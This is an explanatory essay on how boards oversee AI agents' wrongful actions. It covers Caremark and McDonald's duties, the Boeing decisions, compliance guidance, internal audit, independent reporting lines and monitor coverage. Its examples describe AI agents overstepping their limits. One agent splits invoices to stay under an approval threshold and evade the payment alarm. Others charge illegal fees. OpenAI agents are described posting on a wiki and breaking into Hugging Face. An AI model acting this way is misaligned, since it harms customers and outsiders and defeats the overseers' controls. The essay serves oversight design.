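Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claim. An officer must make a good-faith effort to have the information needed to do the job, watch for red flags, and deal with them or report them upward. This duty generally covers only the officer's own area, but an officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside that area. As with directors, liability requires bad faith.

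Five weeks later, in another opinion titled *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against the directors. After the board learned of the harassment, it discussed the subject at several meetings in 2019, and the company revised its policies, brought in outside experts and opened a new hotline for restaurant staff. The directors had responded to the problem, and a court presumes that directors choose their response in good faith.

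Bainbridge (2023), however, argues in *Delaware Court's McDonald's Opinion* that *Caremark* was wrong from the outset and that the decisions built on it have made the mistake worse.

### How a court infers bad faith

Directors do not record decisions to ignore the law, so judges have to infer what they knew and intended from what they did. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) identifies the signs that courts use. One sign is how central the risk was to the company. A board can reasonably leave the safety of the office car park to managers, but if the directors of an ice cream company never ask about contamination, it is harder to believe that they were trying to oversee the company. Courts scrutinise the oversight of central risks more closely partly because neglecting them is stronger evidence of bad faith.

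Shapira also gives a policy reason for holding directors liable when they have no reporting system. Directors may prefer not to know about profitable practices that break rules, because they cannot be held liable for ignoring red flags they never saw. Liability for having no reporting system removes some of that advantage.

A second Boeing case shows how much latitude directors still have. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and nobody had put them back. Stockholders sued again, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

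By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages with reports that the directors had received, and treated nearly all of them as red flags. Zurn thought they were yellow flags at most. In her account, a red flag must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious trouble, so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also resemble the harm that followed. The directors had read, for example, that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were working on the problem and the reports contained no request for the board to act.

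This seems right as far as incentives go. If every item in a board paper could later become evidence of disloyalty, lawyers would advise directors to ask for shorter papers. But it also means a board can be told repeatedly about the same problem, accept a plan that isn't working, and still be safe from liability. Directors who want to know whether an AI system is behaving properly will need to ask for more information than they need to avoid liability under Delaware law.

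The 2026 opinion also separates legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but courts give them wide latitude over business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier decision, which said that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. A board's exposure for a wrongful action by an AI system therefore depends largely on whether the action broke the law. The furniture maker's agent broke only a company rule, so the directors would face almost no risk of liability in an oversight suit, however long the agent went on splitting invoices. If the agent had paid a supplier under government sanctions, the risk would have been legal, and directors who knew and did nothing could have been held liable.

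Shapira describes a related type of claim against directors who knowingly approve a plan to profit by breaking the law, named after a case about the coal company Massey Energy. It would apply to a board that approved an agent designed to charge customers an illegal fee. Better reporting would not help in that case, because the agent would be doing what the board had approved.

### Three boards

In a hypothetical example, a consumer lender incorporated in Delaware uses AI agents to manage its loans. The agents start adding a late fee that state law forbids. A year later the regulator fines the lender $30 million, and a stockholder sues the directors.

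**A board with no reporting system.** The directors approved the agents and never asked to hear about them again. No committee was responsible for overseeing the agents, and managers did not have to report on them. Managers saw complaints about the fee in the fourth month, but the board's minutes for the whole year do not mention the complaints. These facts closely resemble those in Blue Bell. Obeying lending law is central to a lender's business, so the claim would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

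The directors' best defence would be that the company had a general system for reporting breaches of lending law to the board, which covered fees charged by people and by software. Delaware law does not require a separate system for AI. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin, warns that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting system for AI, and that a patchwork of checks lower down in the company is not enough. This probably overstates the risk of liability, since courts excuse boards that make a real attempt to set up a reporting system. The warning is more useful as practical advice, because a general system that relies on employees to notice and admit mistakes may catch very little once AI agents do most of the work.

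**A board whose system gave no warning.** Here the lender has software that compares each fee with a table of legal limits, and the risk committee reads a quarterly report on the results. Someone loaded an old table, so every report shows no violations. The directors would almost certainly win in court. They made an effort, no red flag reached them, and Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. A better board might have asked who had last checked the table, but failing to ask is carelessness at worst. The company would still have to pay the fine for overcharging its customers.

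**A board that was warned and did nothing.** In April the chief compliance officer tells the risk committee that agents have charged the fee on 1,900 accounts and that the company's lawyers consider it illegal. The minutes record that the committee "noted" the presentation. Nobody asks for a fix or a deadline, and the agents keep charging the fee until the regulator arrives in November. This is the strongest of the three claims, because the warning was specific, concerned a breach of law and matched the later harm exactly.

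Even a modest response would change the result. If the committee had ordered managers to stop the fee, the directors would probably be safe even if the engineers' repair had failed, because Delaware judges do not second-guess the timing or success of a correction made in good faith. The 2026 Boeing decision would also help the directors considerably if the warning had appeared on page 61 of a routine report, marked yellow with a plan for improvement beside it.

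Suppose instead that the compliance officer knew in April and never told the committee. The directors would be in the position of the second board, and the claim would be against the officer under the McDonald's decision. It would also cover the head of engineering if that person was an officer and knew the fee was illegal. Junior engineers who had seen the same accounts would not owe an officer's duty of oversight.

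OpenAI's main operating company is a Delaware corporation, so the same distinction applies there. The responders who found the message board in June were presumably not officers, but some of the executives who received the two employees' emails about weak monitoring probably were. Those emails were probably not red flags in the legal sense, because a warning about weak monitoring falls short of evidence that the company was breaking the law.

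### When an AI system filters the warnings

Many companies now also use AI for monitoring. It screens transactions, looks for anomalies and sorts internal complaints, so it affects what directors eventually hear. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this leaves the legal standard unchanged but gives directors a new category of red flag to watch for, namely signs that the monitoring system itself is failing. These include a falling number of alerts, a decline in the model's accuracy as conditions change, and a gap between what the monitor finds and what regulators or whistleblowers report.

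At the lender, such a sign might be a falling alert rate alongside rising complaints. In January its monitor raises 200 alerts on 50,000 accounts, or 4 for every 1,000. By December the agents manage 100,000 accounts and the monitor raises 40 alerts, or 0.4 for every 1,000, a fall of 90%. This could mean that the agents have improved, but if complaints about fees have tripled over the same period, it is more likely that the monitor has stopped detecting something. The alert figures alone would reassure a director, who needs to see the complaints as well to have a reason to ask for a check.

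Matera also presents the directors' defence, which is that a board "cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes", and that making directors liable for whatever a model misses would turn a rule about bad faith into one about negligence. This is correct under Delaware law, which protects the board with the outdated table and would also protect it if a language model had made the mistake.

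The two positions are compatible because the directors' duty depends on what they knew. Before any sign of trouble, they need to make a reasonable effort to set up the monitor and have someone review it. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* takes this to mean a named manager responsible for the system, regular reports to the board, periodic review of the system's performance and a way to escalate anomalies. If the directors then learn that the monitor is missing things and continue to rely on it, their inaction starts to look like conscious disregard.

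Matera's use of precedent is less convincing. He presents *Stone v. Ritter* as a case decided on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the directors won that case, partly because no red flags had reached them. The 2026 Boeing decision, which came five months after his articles, makes his new category harder to use in court. A falling alert rate is ambiguous, and a judge who wants evidence of a clear breach of law may well call it a yellow flag rather than a red one.

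A plaintiff might do better by attacking the original design. The McDonald's decision repeats an old principle that directors may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds for suspicion. It isn't obvious that they may assume the same of an AI agent, since Zhang and colleagues' tests and many public incidents show agents exceeding their instructions. A board that let one AI system supervise others, without ever having the supervising system tested, could have trouble showing that it had made a reasonable effort. Courts have not yet tested this argument.

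### No oversight judgment on AI conduct yet

Matera and Akin both wrote about AI and the oversight duty in March 2026, and neither cited an oversight suit over the conduct of an AI system. This section therefore has no such case to report, and its statements about AI all come from applying older decisions.

The closest precedent is a cybersecurity case. Hackers broke into SolarWinds, a software company, and used its product to reach its customers. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee the risk. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2023. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that the court treated cybersecurity as mission critical for an online service provider. The plaintiffs still lost, because criminal attacks are mostly a business risk unless a law prescribes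 how to protect against them.

The Center thinks AI risk could count as mission critical where AI is the essence of the business or central to its operations, and perhaps where it supports work in a high-risk area. OpenAI easily meets that test. A bank that uses AI to detect money laundering probably does too, but the furniture maker doesn't.

Meson discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants allege that Workday's AI screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. The suit is against a supplier under employment law and doesn't address whether any director failed in oversight. But if it ended in a large judgment, stockholders could ask what Workday's board had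 known.

### What prosecutors ask

A company can face criminal charges even if its directors are not liable to its stockholders, and prosecutors judge its compliance programme by a more demanding test. The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides them in deciding whether to charge a company, what penalty to seek and whether to impose an outside monitor. Prosecutors consider whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Good faith helps, but a programme that misses serious crimes does poorly on the third question.

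The September 2024 revision added questions about AI. Prosecutors ask whether the company has assessed how AI could affect its ability to obey the law, what controls limit the technology to its intended purpose, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to judge it. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values. The guidance sets no time limit, but a company that has never recorded when a wrongful action began and when someone recognised it will have no answer. If customers noticed the problem first, the company will find it hard to defend a claim that it detects such decisions quickly.

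Under the guidance, prosecutors also ask what compliance expertise the directors could draw on, what information they examined in the area where the misconduct took place, and whether they met compliance staff in private. The lender with the outdated table could answer the question about information reasonably well, since its committee read a report every quarter. It would do worse on detection, because the fee continued for a year.

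These questions are not legal requirements, and a company can answer some of them badly and still avoid prosecution, but they affect what companies agree to afterwards. Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department over the 737 MAX combined a criminal penalty of $243.6 million with duties to improve its compliance programme. The later door plug accident did not support a claim against the directors, but it led the department to conclude that Boeing had broken the agreement, which reopened the criminal case against the company.

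### Europe's code and British law

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is more specific about who does what. Its chapter on safety and security is for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

Under the code, a signatory should assign responsibility for "systemic risks", large-scale harms arising from the most capable models, at every level of the company. The board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages those risks. A company can meet this part of the code by giving the task to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. Senior executives manage the risks and the response to serious incidents. A different executive, who does not run research or product development,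 supports and monitors that work. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Delaware law leaves almost all of this to the directors' discretion. Under the code, if a board committee had never heard of the subject, an official could find that gap on an organisation chart before anything went wrong. But the code covers few companies and only the gravest risks. It would not cover a lender's illegal fees, and very probably would not cover agents posting on a nearly abandoned wiki.

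Section 174 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in that job, and a director with special expertise has to meet a higher standard. Unlike in Delaware, a plaintiff does not have to prove bad faith.

The leading case on supervision arose from the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million on unauthorised trades. He was able to hide the losses for years because he also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three former directors from managing companies for incompetence rather than dishonesty. The judge held that directors may delegate work to people they trust but must keep enough knowledge of the business to supervise that work.

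Under that standard, the lender's second board would face a greater risk of liability than in Delaware. A British judge could ask whether a reasonably diligent director would have wanted to know who had checked the table of legal limits, and would not need to find that anyone had deliberately ignored a problem.

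## Whether information must reach the board independently of the building team

A director who wanted to know who had last checked the lender's table of legal limits would probably ask the chief executive. The chief executive would ask the head of engineering, who would ask the engineer who had loaded the old table, and the answer would come back through the same people. The board could insist on a second source that none of them controls. Whether a rule requires the board to do this is a separate question from whether its oversight would work without a second source.

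### What existing rules demand

No general rule requires a company to give its board an independent source of information about AI systems. Delaware law leaves the design of the reporting system to the directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found that developers of the most advanced models have no legal duty to employ internal auditors, and that the EU AI Act itself contains no rule on the subject.

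The EU's code of practice comes closer, because it requires signatories to give the board an assessment of how they manage the most serious risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the company may still choose whether employees or outsiders do the assessment.

Finance has stricter rules. Since 2002, US law has made a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance on the models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. They advised that the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who built it or use it, and should have no stake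 in whether it passes.

None of these rules mentions a purchasing agent that splits invoices. If the furniture maker is not a listed company, it could rely entirely on what the building team tells its managers without breaking any rule.

### The case for a second route

People who build a system have reasons to describe it favourably. Schuett points out that the researchers who test a model during training are often the ones who developed it, and that they want to release it quickly. They may play down a worrying result without realising it. Several AI companies have also promised to pause development if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

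Honest builders may also misclassify what they find. OpenAI treated its agents' posts on the German wiki as a research finding, and researchers write up findings when they have time. A compliance officer would more likely have asked whether the wiki's owner had agreed to the posts.

The people closest to an event may not see why it matters. The team at OpenAI that noticed the message board in late May may not have known that a highly persistent model would soon train with access to it. But this example only weakly supports an independent path to the board, because someone still had to recognise that the news was worth reporting, and if the team were not the builders, a route around the builders would have changed nothing.

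Directors depend on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett says a board needs to know both how large the risks are, which the chief risk officer reports, and how far it can trust that estimate, which the head of internal audit reports. A board with only the chief risk officer's report cannot judge the method behind the estimate.

Schuett mentions OpenAI's board as a cautionary example. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. Schuett adds that many details are not public and that it is hard to tell what internal auditors would have changed.

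An example with invented numbers shows how much a second route could add if it doesn't depend on managers. Suppose news of a wrongful action has to pass from an engineer to a team lead, then to the head of engineering, the chief executive and the board. If each of the four hand-offs succeeds 80% of the time, the board hears about 41% of such events (0.8⁴). Suppose an auditor also reads the logs directly and reports half of all events to the board, regardless of whether managers pass them on. The auditor would then report half of the 59% that the first route misses, so the board would hear about 70% in total.

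If the auditor instead works from summaries that the team lead sends to the head of engineering, the auditor can learn only of the 64% of events that get through the first two hand-offs, and the board hears of 52% of all events. The auditor is just as diligent in both cases, but most of the benefit disappears because both routes now miss any event lost in the first two hand-offs.

Evidence from real companies is fairly weak. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. None of the studies concerned AI systems.

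### The case against

Internal audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could have found flaws that added weeks or months. But he argues that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows what a rushed release can cost, but an auditor of risk management probably would not have caught a chatbot's factual errors.

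More seriously, audits are too slow to serve as alarms. Gomez and colleagues say a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI's auditors had started one on 26 May, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July, possibly after the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An independent path therefore needs a way to get information to a director the same day, before anyone has audited it.

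Auditors who are independent of the builders are also separated from the people who understand the system. Schuett says few candidates know both AI and internal auditing, and suggests hiring some from each field and training them in the other. An auditor who has never read an agent's log might accept an engineer's assurance that two payments for one invoice are normal. A company could move engineers into the audit team, but some of them would then be checking controls they had recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. The American bank guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation work themselves, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically.

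Directors can have too much to read when several departments and outside firms each send the board a report, a problem Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". Boeing's directors received plenty of safety reports before the door plug blew off. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) describes a survey by the Center for Audit Quality and Deloitte, which found that audit committees were doing more to oversee AI but that their members were still preparing for the job. Sending them raw logs would not help. Someone has to select what directors see, and an independent path changes only who makes that selection.

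Finally, management may capture the independent function. Executives can cut an auditor's budget, delay access or make it known that critical reports will hurt careers. JPMorgan Chase had a separate model review group when its Chief Investment Office adopted a new model for measuring trading risk in January 2012. A specialist in that office had built the model, which roughly halved the reported risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that the office had pressed for quick approval, and that the reviewers may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The office's trades went on to lose more than $6 billion. The new model was only one of the causes, but the case shows that a separate review group gives little protection if its members can't refuse approval.

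These objections apply more to a second complete reporting system than to an independent path to the board. The builders can keep explaining what their system does, but someone else needs to check a sample of their statements against the logs and be free to call a director when the two don't match. This seems worth doing for a company whose agents can break laws or harm outsiders, although nobody has yet compared AI companies that do this with those that don't.

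### Five ways to arrange it

| Design | Who brings news to the board | Who can stop or soften it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports through management | The builders' superiors | The builders and every manager above them | All the news passes through people with a stake in it |
| Dual reporting lines | A risk or safety officer who answers to the chief executive and to a board committee | The chief executive, informally | The same person sets the officer's pay and hears the officer's criticism |
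| Internal audit | Auditors who answer to the audit committee | Managers, through budgets and delays | Slow, and dependent on scarce skills |
| Outside auditor | A firm or research group under contract | Whoever hires it and sets its scope | Limited access, and a wish to be hired again |
| Board committee with its own staff | Employees who work for the directors | Nobody below the board, if the staff can open the logs themselves | Expensive, and easily out of touch with daily work |

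Dual reporting is cheap and can be fast, because the officer already works in the organisation. It works badly if the officer also makes the decisions that need checking, because an officer who approved a deployment isn't an independent source on whether it was wise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether the post belongs with the people who make decisions or with those who challenge them.

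A committee with its own staff gives directors the most control, but few companies other than the largest could justify one. The lender could get much of the benefit by letting its risk committee borrow two internal auditors and hire a specialist when needed.

### Internal audit in detail

Schuett's proposal starts from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use in some form. Employees who build and run the product are the first line and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line and support and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line, and because they run nothing themselves, they can tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

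Schuett gives internal auditors three tasks at an AI company. First, they would look for risk management that doesn't work, for example by checking how the company chose which dangerous abilities to test for, or by sitting in on meetings to see whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. Second, they would give the board more accurate information. Third, they would take confidential disclosures from employees, which they could pass to directors. Schuett accepts that internal auditors don't typically do this third task.

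His paper leaves open how a company would set this up, and Gomez and colleagues take that up with four design choices.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and few specialists can do the work. Auditing the surrounding systems means testing whether logs are complete, whether monitors raise useful alerts and whether responders can contain an incident. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this. Auditing decision-making is cheapest but can miss what happens in practice. In 2017 Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies, but intruders got in through a known software flaw that it had left unpatched.

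The best place to start when checking for wrongful actions by agents is the systems around them. An auditor at the furniture maker can discover that the payment alarm doesn't go off for amounts below $10,000 without knowing why a language model splits invoices.

Employees who audit their own company know it well and can read sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, though it knows less about the systems and may hope to sell consultancy as well. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with an employee leading the audit and bringing in specialists. Companies can also change the arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its whole internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

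Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the risks behind their audit plan at least annually, and the accompanying guidance recommends doing so quarterly. An AI company may retrain its agents several times between annual audits. Auditing everything quarterly would exhaust the engineers who answer auditors' questions, so Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the annual cycle, adding unscheduled reviews after incidents and automating some checks. Automated checks run continuously, but someone has to audit the software that performs them.

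The paper sorts information into four types: structural (organisation charts and policies), procedural (how staff are meant to carry out the policies), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, test results and the model itself). An auditor can judge from structural and procedural information whether a control looks sensibly designed, but needs operational and technical information to find out whether it works.

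Technical access carries dangers at a company whose model is worth stealing, but it can be limited. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the private written reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it is much less likely to reveal an incident that the company has missed.

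### What AI companies had put in writing

Stelling and colleagues rated the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% overall. The ratings for five of the companies on three kinds of independent oversight were as follows.

| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee |
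|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks gave internal auditors no part in checking AI risks. They may still have had internal auditors, since Amazon and Meta are among the seven and listed companies of their size normally have an audit department. Even Microsoft earned only half marks, because its framework mentions independent internal audit but doesn't make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or just compliance with procedure.

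Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Some companies had better-developed systems than others for reporting to management and the board. At Anthropic, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At Amazon, a report that a model had crossed a critical threshold went to senior managers and the company's lawyers. xAI scored zero for reporting to management and the board.

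OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the board of Naver, a South Korean company, had the strongest powers on paper. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee can see how the company handles risks, require reports from its leaders, review their decisions and, where necessary, reverse them. The incidents of 2026 showed that such powers are limited, because a committee can demand a report on a message board only if someone has told it that the message board exists. Internal audit is one function that could have told the committee without going through management, but OpenAI scored zero for internal audit, compared with 90% for its committee.

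The ratings cover documents rather than conduct, and some of those documents have changed. Anthropic replaced its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing. All the ratings predate the promises that six large companies made to the White House in September 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor should make its own assessment.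 A committee of independent directors should receive reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that problems get fixed.

The last layer gives information an independent path to the board, because the auditors report to the committee as well as to management. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI had a strong committee but no audit function, which this layer would provide.

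The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of employees to watch over the safety of their models |
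| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitment about the board committee is the weakest. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed outright to hire the auditor but "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. Under these dates, managers could choose the auditor a month before the committee meets to review compliance, and the auditor could start work before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. A committee that already exists could avoid the first problem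 by appointing the auditor itself.

The accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair. A company can satisfy the accord's wording by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow audit.

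### How to judge whether a source is independent

A director can learn a good deal from the answers to these questions about an auditor, safety officer or investigator:

- **Who appoints, pays and dismisses this person?** The answer should be the board or its committee. If the chief executive sets the pay, the committee should at least approve it, and nobody should be able to dismiss the person without the committee's consent.
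- **Who decides what to examine, and for which dates?** An auditor who may look only at July will not find what happened in May.
- **Can this person open the raw logs without asking the builders?** A prepared extract is acceptable only if the auditor can check it against the full record.
- **Can this person meet directors alone?** Such meetings should happen on a regular schedule, so that asking for one does not look like an accusation.
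- **Who can change the report before directors read it?** Managers may correct facts and add a reply, but the committee should be able to see the original.
- **Did this person help build the system, and does the firm hope to sell the company something else?**
- **Who checks that repairs took place?** It should not be only the team that promised them.

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents by Wijk and colleagues does well on payment and access to records, but OpenAI kept some control over its scope and editing. A board that wanted to know how its own managers had behaved would need to commission a different investigation.

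No source will pass every test, and a salaried internal auditor never looks as independent as an outsider. For learning of wrongful actions, access to the logs and private meetings with directors probably matter more than appearances, because even the most independent person needs evidence and a way to tell the board about it.

### A quarterly report on internal AI use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before the public sees them. Anthropic staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report on the risks of this use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for these reports. The standard is mainly for the developers' own safety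 and testing teams, and secondarily for regulators and auditors, but boards can adapt most of it.

In their report, they have to argue, with evidence, that the model is acceptably safe to use inside the company. The report covers whether the model could cause serious harm, whether it shows any inclination to, and whether its permissions and monitoring would let it. The authors expect that arguments based on the model's lack of ability will weaken as models improve, and think that arguments based on monitoring are strongest when people regularly attack the monitoring to test it.

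Several of their rules would suit any board paper. Authors should give the strongest case against their own conclusion, admit uncertainty and explain what they have left out. They should deliberately set a low bar for including strange behaviour by a model. If something undermines the argument for safety, an update should follow within 14 days rather than wait for the next quarter.

Boards should depart from Delaney and colleagues' proposal in one respect, by also covering failures in which a model lacks the ability to do its task. The proposal leaves these out because it focuses on goal-directed misbehaviour. Directors need to hear about both kinds of wrongful action, partly because, when the report is due, nobody may know which kind occurred.

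At the lender, the report to the risk committee might fit on two pages. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for the quarter | Who supplies it, and who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and permissions | Agents manage 100,000 accounts. Since May they can also waive fees of up to $50 | Engineering; internal audit compares it with the access settings |
| Incidents | Three, with the date each began, the date staff recognised it and the number of customers affected | Compliance; internal audit reads the underlying notes |
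| Monitoring | Software examined 70% of fees. Nobody examined the rest | Engineering; internal audit recounts from the raw logs |
| Test of the monitoring | Auditors put 20 illegal fees into a test copy, and the software flagged 13 | Internal audit |
| Evidence against the main conclusion | Alerts fell by half while complaints about fees rose by 40% | Customer service, directly |
| Disagreements | Engineering calls one incident a display error. Compliance thinks customers paid too much | Both departments, in their own words |
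| Unfinished repairs | The correction to the fee table, promised for April, is still open | Internal audit |

The entry on disagreements may be the most useful. When a report passes through management, someone usually settles disagreements before it reaches the board, so directors see only the winning side. Considering an unresolved disagreement takes them a few minutes.

The building team writes part of this report because it knows the system best. People outside the team write the sections on incidents, tests and unfinished repairs, and check the team's figures. The head of internal audit should also be able to send the committee a separate note that no manager has seen.

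### When the builder is a supplier

A company that buys its AI agent has some independence from the team that built it. The furniture maker's directors do not employ the engineers who built the model, and the only employees whose careers depend on the model's reputation are those who chose and configured it. But the company also has less access to the builders, so its internal auditor cannot simply go and ask them for the logs.

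The 2011 bank guidance dealt with a similar problem, since many banks bought models whose workings the supplier kept secret. Regulators still expected banks to validate these models by asking the supplier for evidence of how it had developed and tested them, and by comparing the models' results with what happened to the banks' own customers. Banks also needed a plan in case the supplier stopped supporting a model.

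The furniture maker can do the same with its bank statement. Once a month, an accountant from outside the purchasing department lists every supplier who received two or more payments on one invoice and checks those payments against the $10,000 limit. The agent can't edit the statement, and neither can the supplier or the employee who configured the agent. The accountant sends the result to the finance director and the chair of the audit committee at the same time. In the earlier example, a check at the end of March would have found all twelve split invoices about a week after the compliance officer did, but without relying on a clerk to make a note.

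The contract should cover what doesn't appear on the bank statement. It can give the buyer's auditors the right to see full logs after an incident. Notices from the supplier about model changes or incidents elsewhere should go to someone besides the manager who bought the system, who may be reluctant to pass them on. A small buyer will often have to accept the supplier's standard terms and an outside firm's certificate instead. These certificates mostly cover security controls, and a supplier could pass every check and still provide an agent that uses a valid login to split invoices.

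## Finding wrongful actions that nobody has reported

At the furniture maker, the accountant who compares the bank statement with the invoices each month would find split payments even if no clerk had noticed them. The same check would miss an agent that emailed the company's price list to a competitor, because the email would not appear on the bank statement. An organisation therefore needs several ways of finding wrongful actions.

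| Source of discovery | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Speed | Who learns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Agents' tool calls and written reasoning | Activity outside its coverage, and steps that look harmless one at a time | Usually minutes | Security or safety staff, or the person using the agent |
| Ordinary security alerts | Networks, accounts and servers | Wrongful actions that use valid access in normal ways | Fast once something unusual happens, which may be weeks after onset | Security staff |
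| Re-reading old logs | Any records that still exist | Anything nobody thinks to search for | Often months after the event | The investigators |
| Human review of a sample | A few records in full | Rare events | Days or weeks | The reviewer |
| Users | The results of their own tasks | Mistakes that look right or benefit them | Minutes, or never | Customer support or the supplier |
| Injured outsiders | Their own systems and money | Where the harm came from | Days to months, or never | The outsider's own staff |

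### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor or reviewer examines. Recall is the share of wrongful actions in the examined activity that the monitor or reviewer flags. In the invented example of the lender's quarterly report, the software's coverage was 70% of fees. Its recall was 65%, because it flagged 13 of the 20 illegal fees that auditors had planted.

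Suppose the lender's agents charged 200 illegal fees that quarter, spread evenly over the accounts. The software would examine 140 of them and flag 91, which is 45.5% of all the illegal fees (0.70 × 0.65). Of the 109 it missed, 60 would be outside its coverage and 49 would have passed its check. Raising recall to 90% would bring the number found to 126, while extending coverage to every account would bring it to 130. Extending coverage may be much easier if it only means connecting the software to the remaining accounts.

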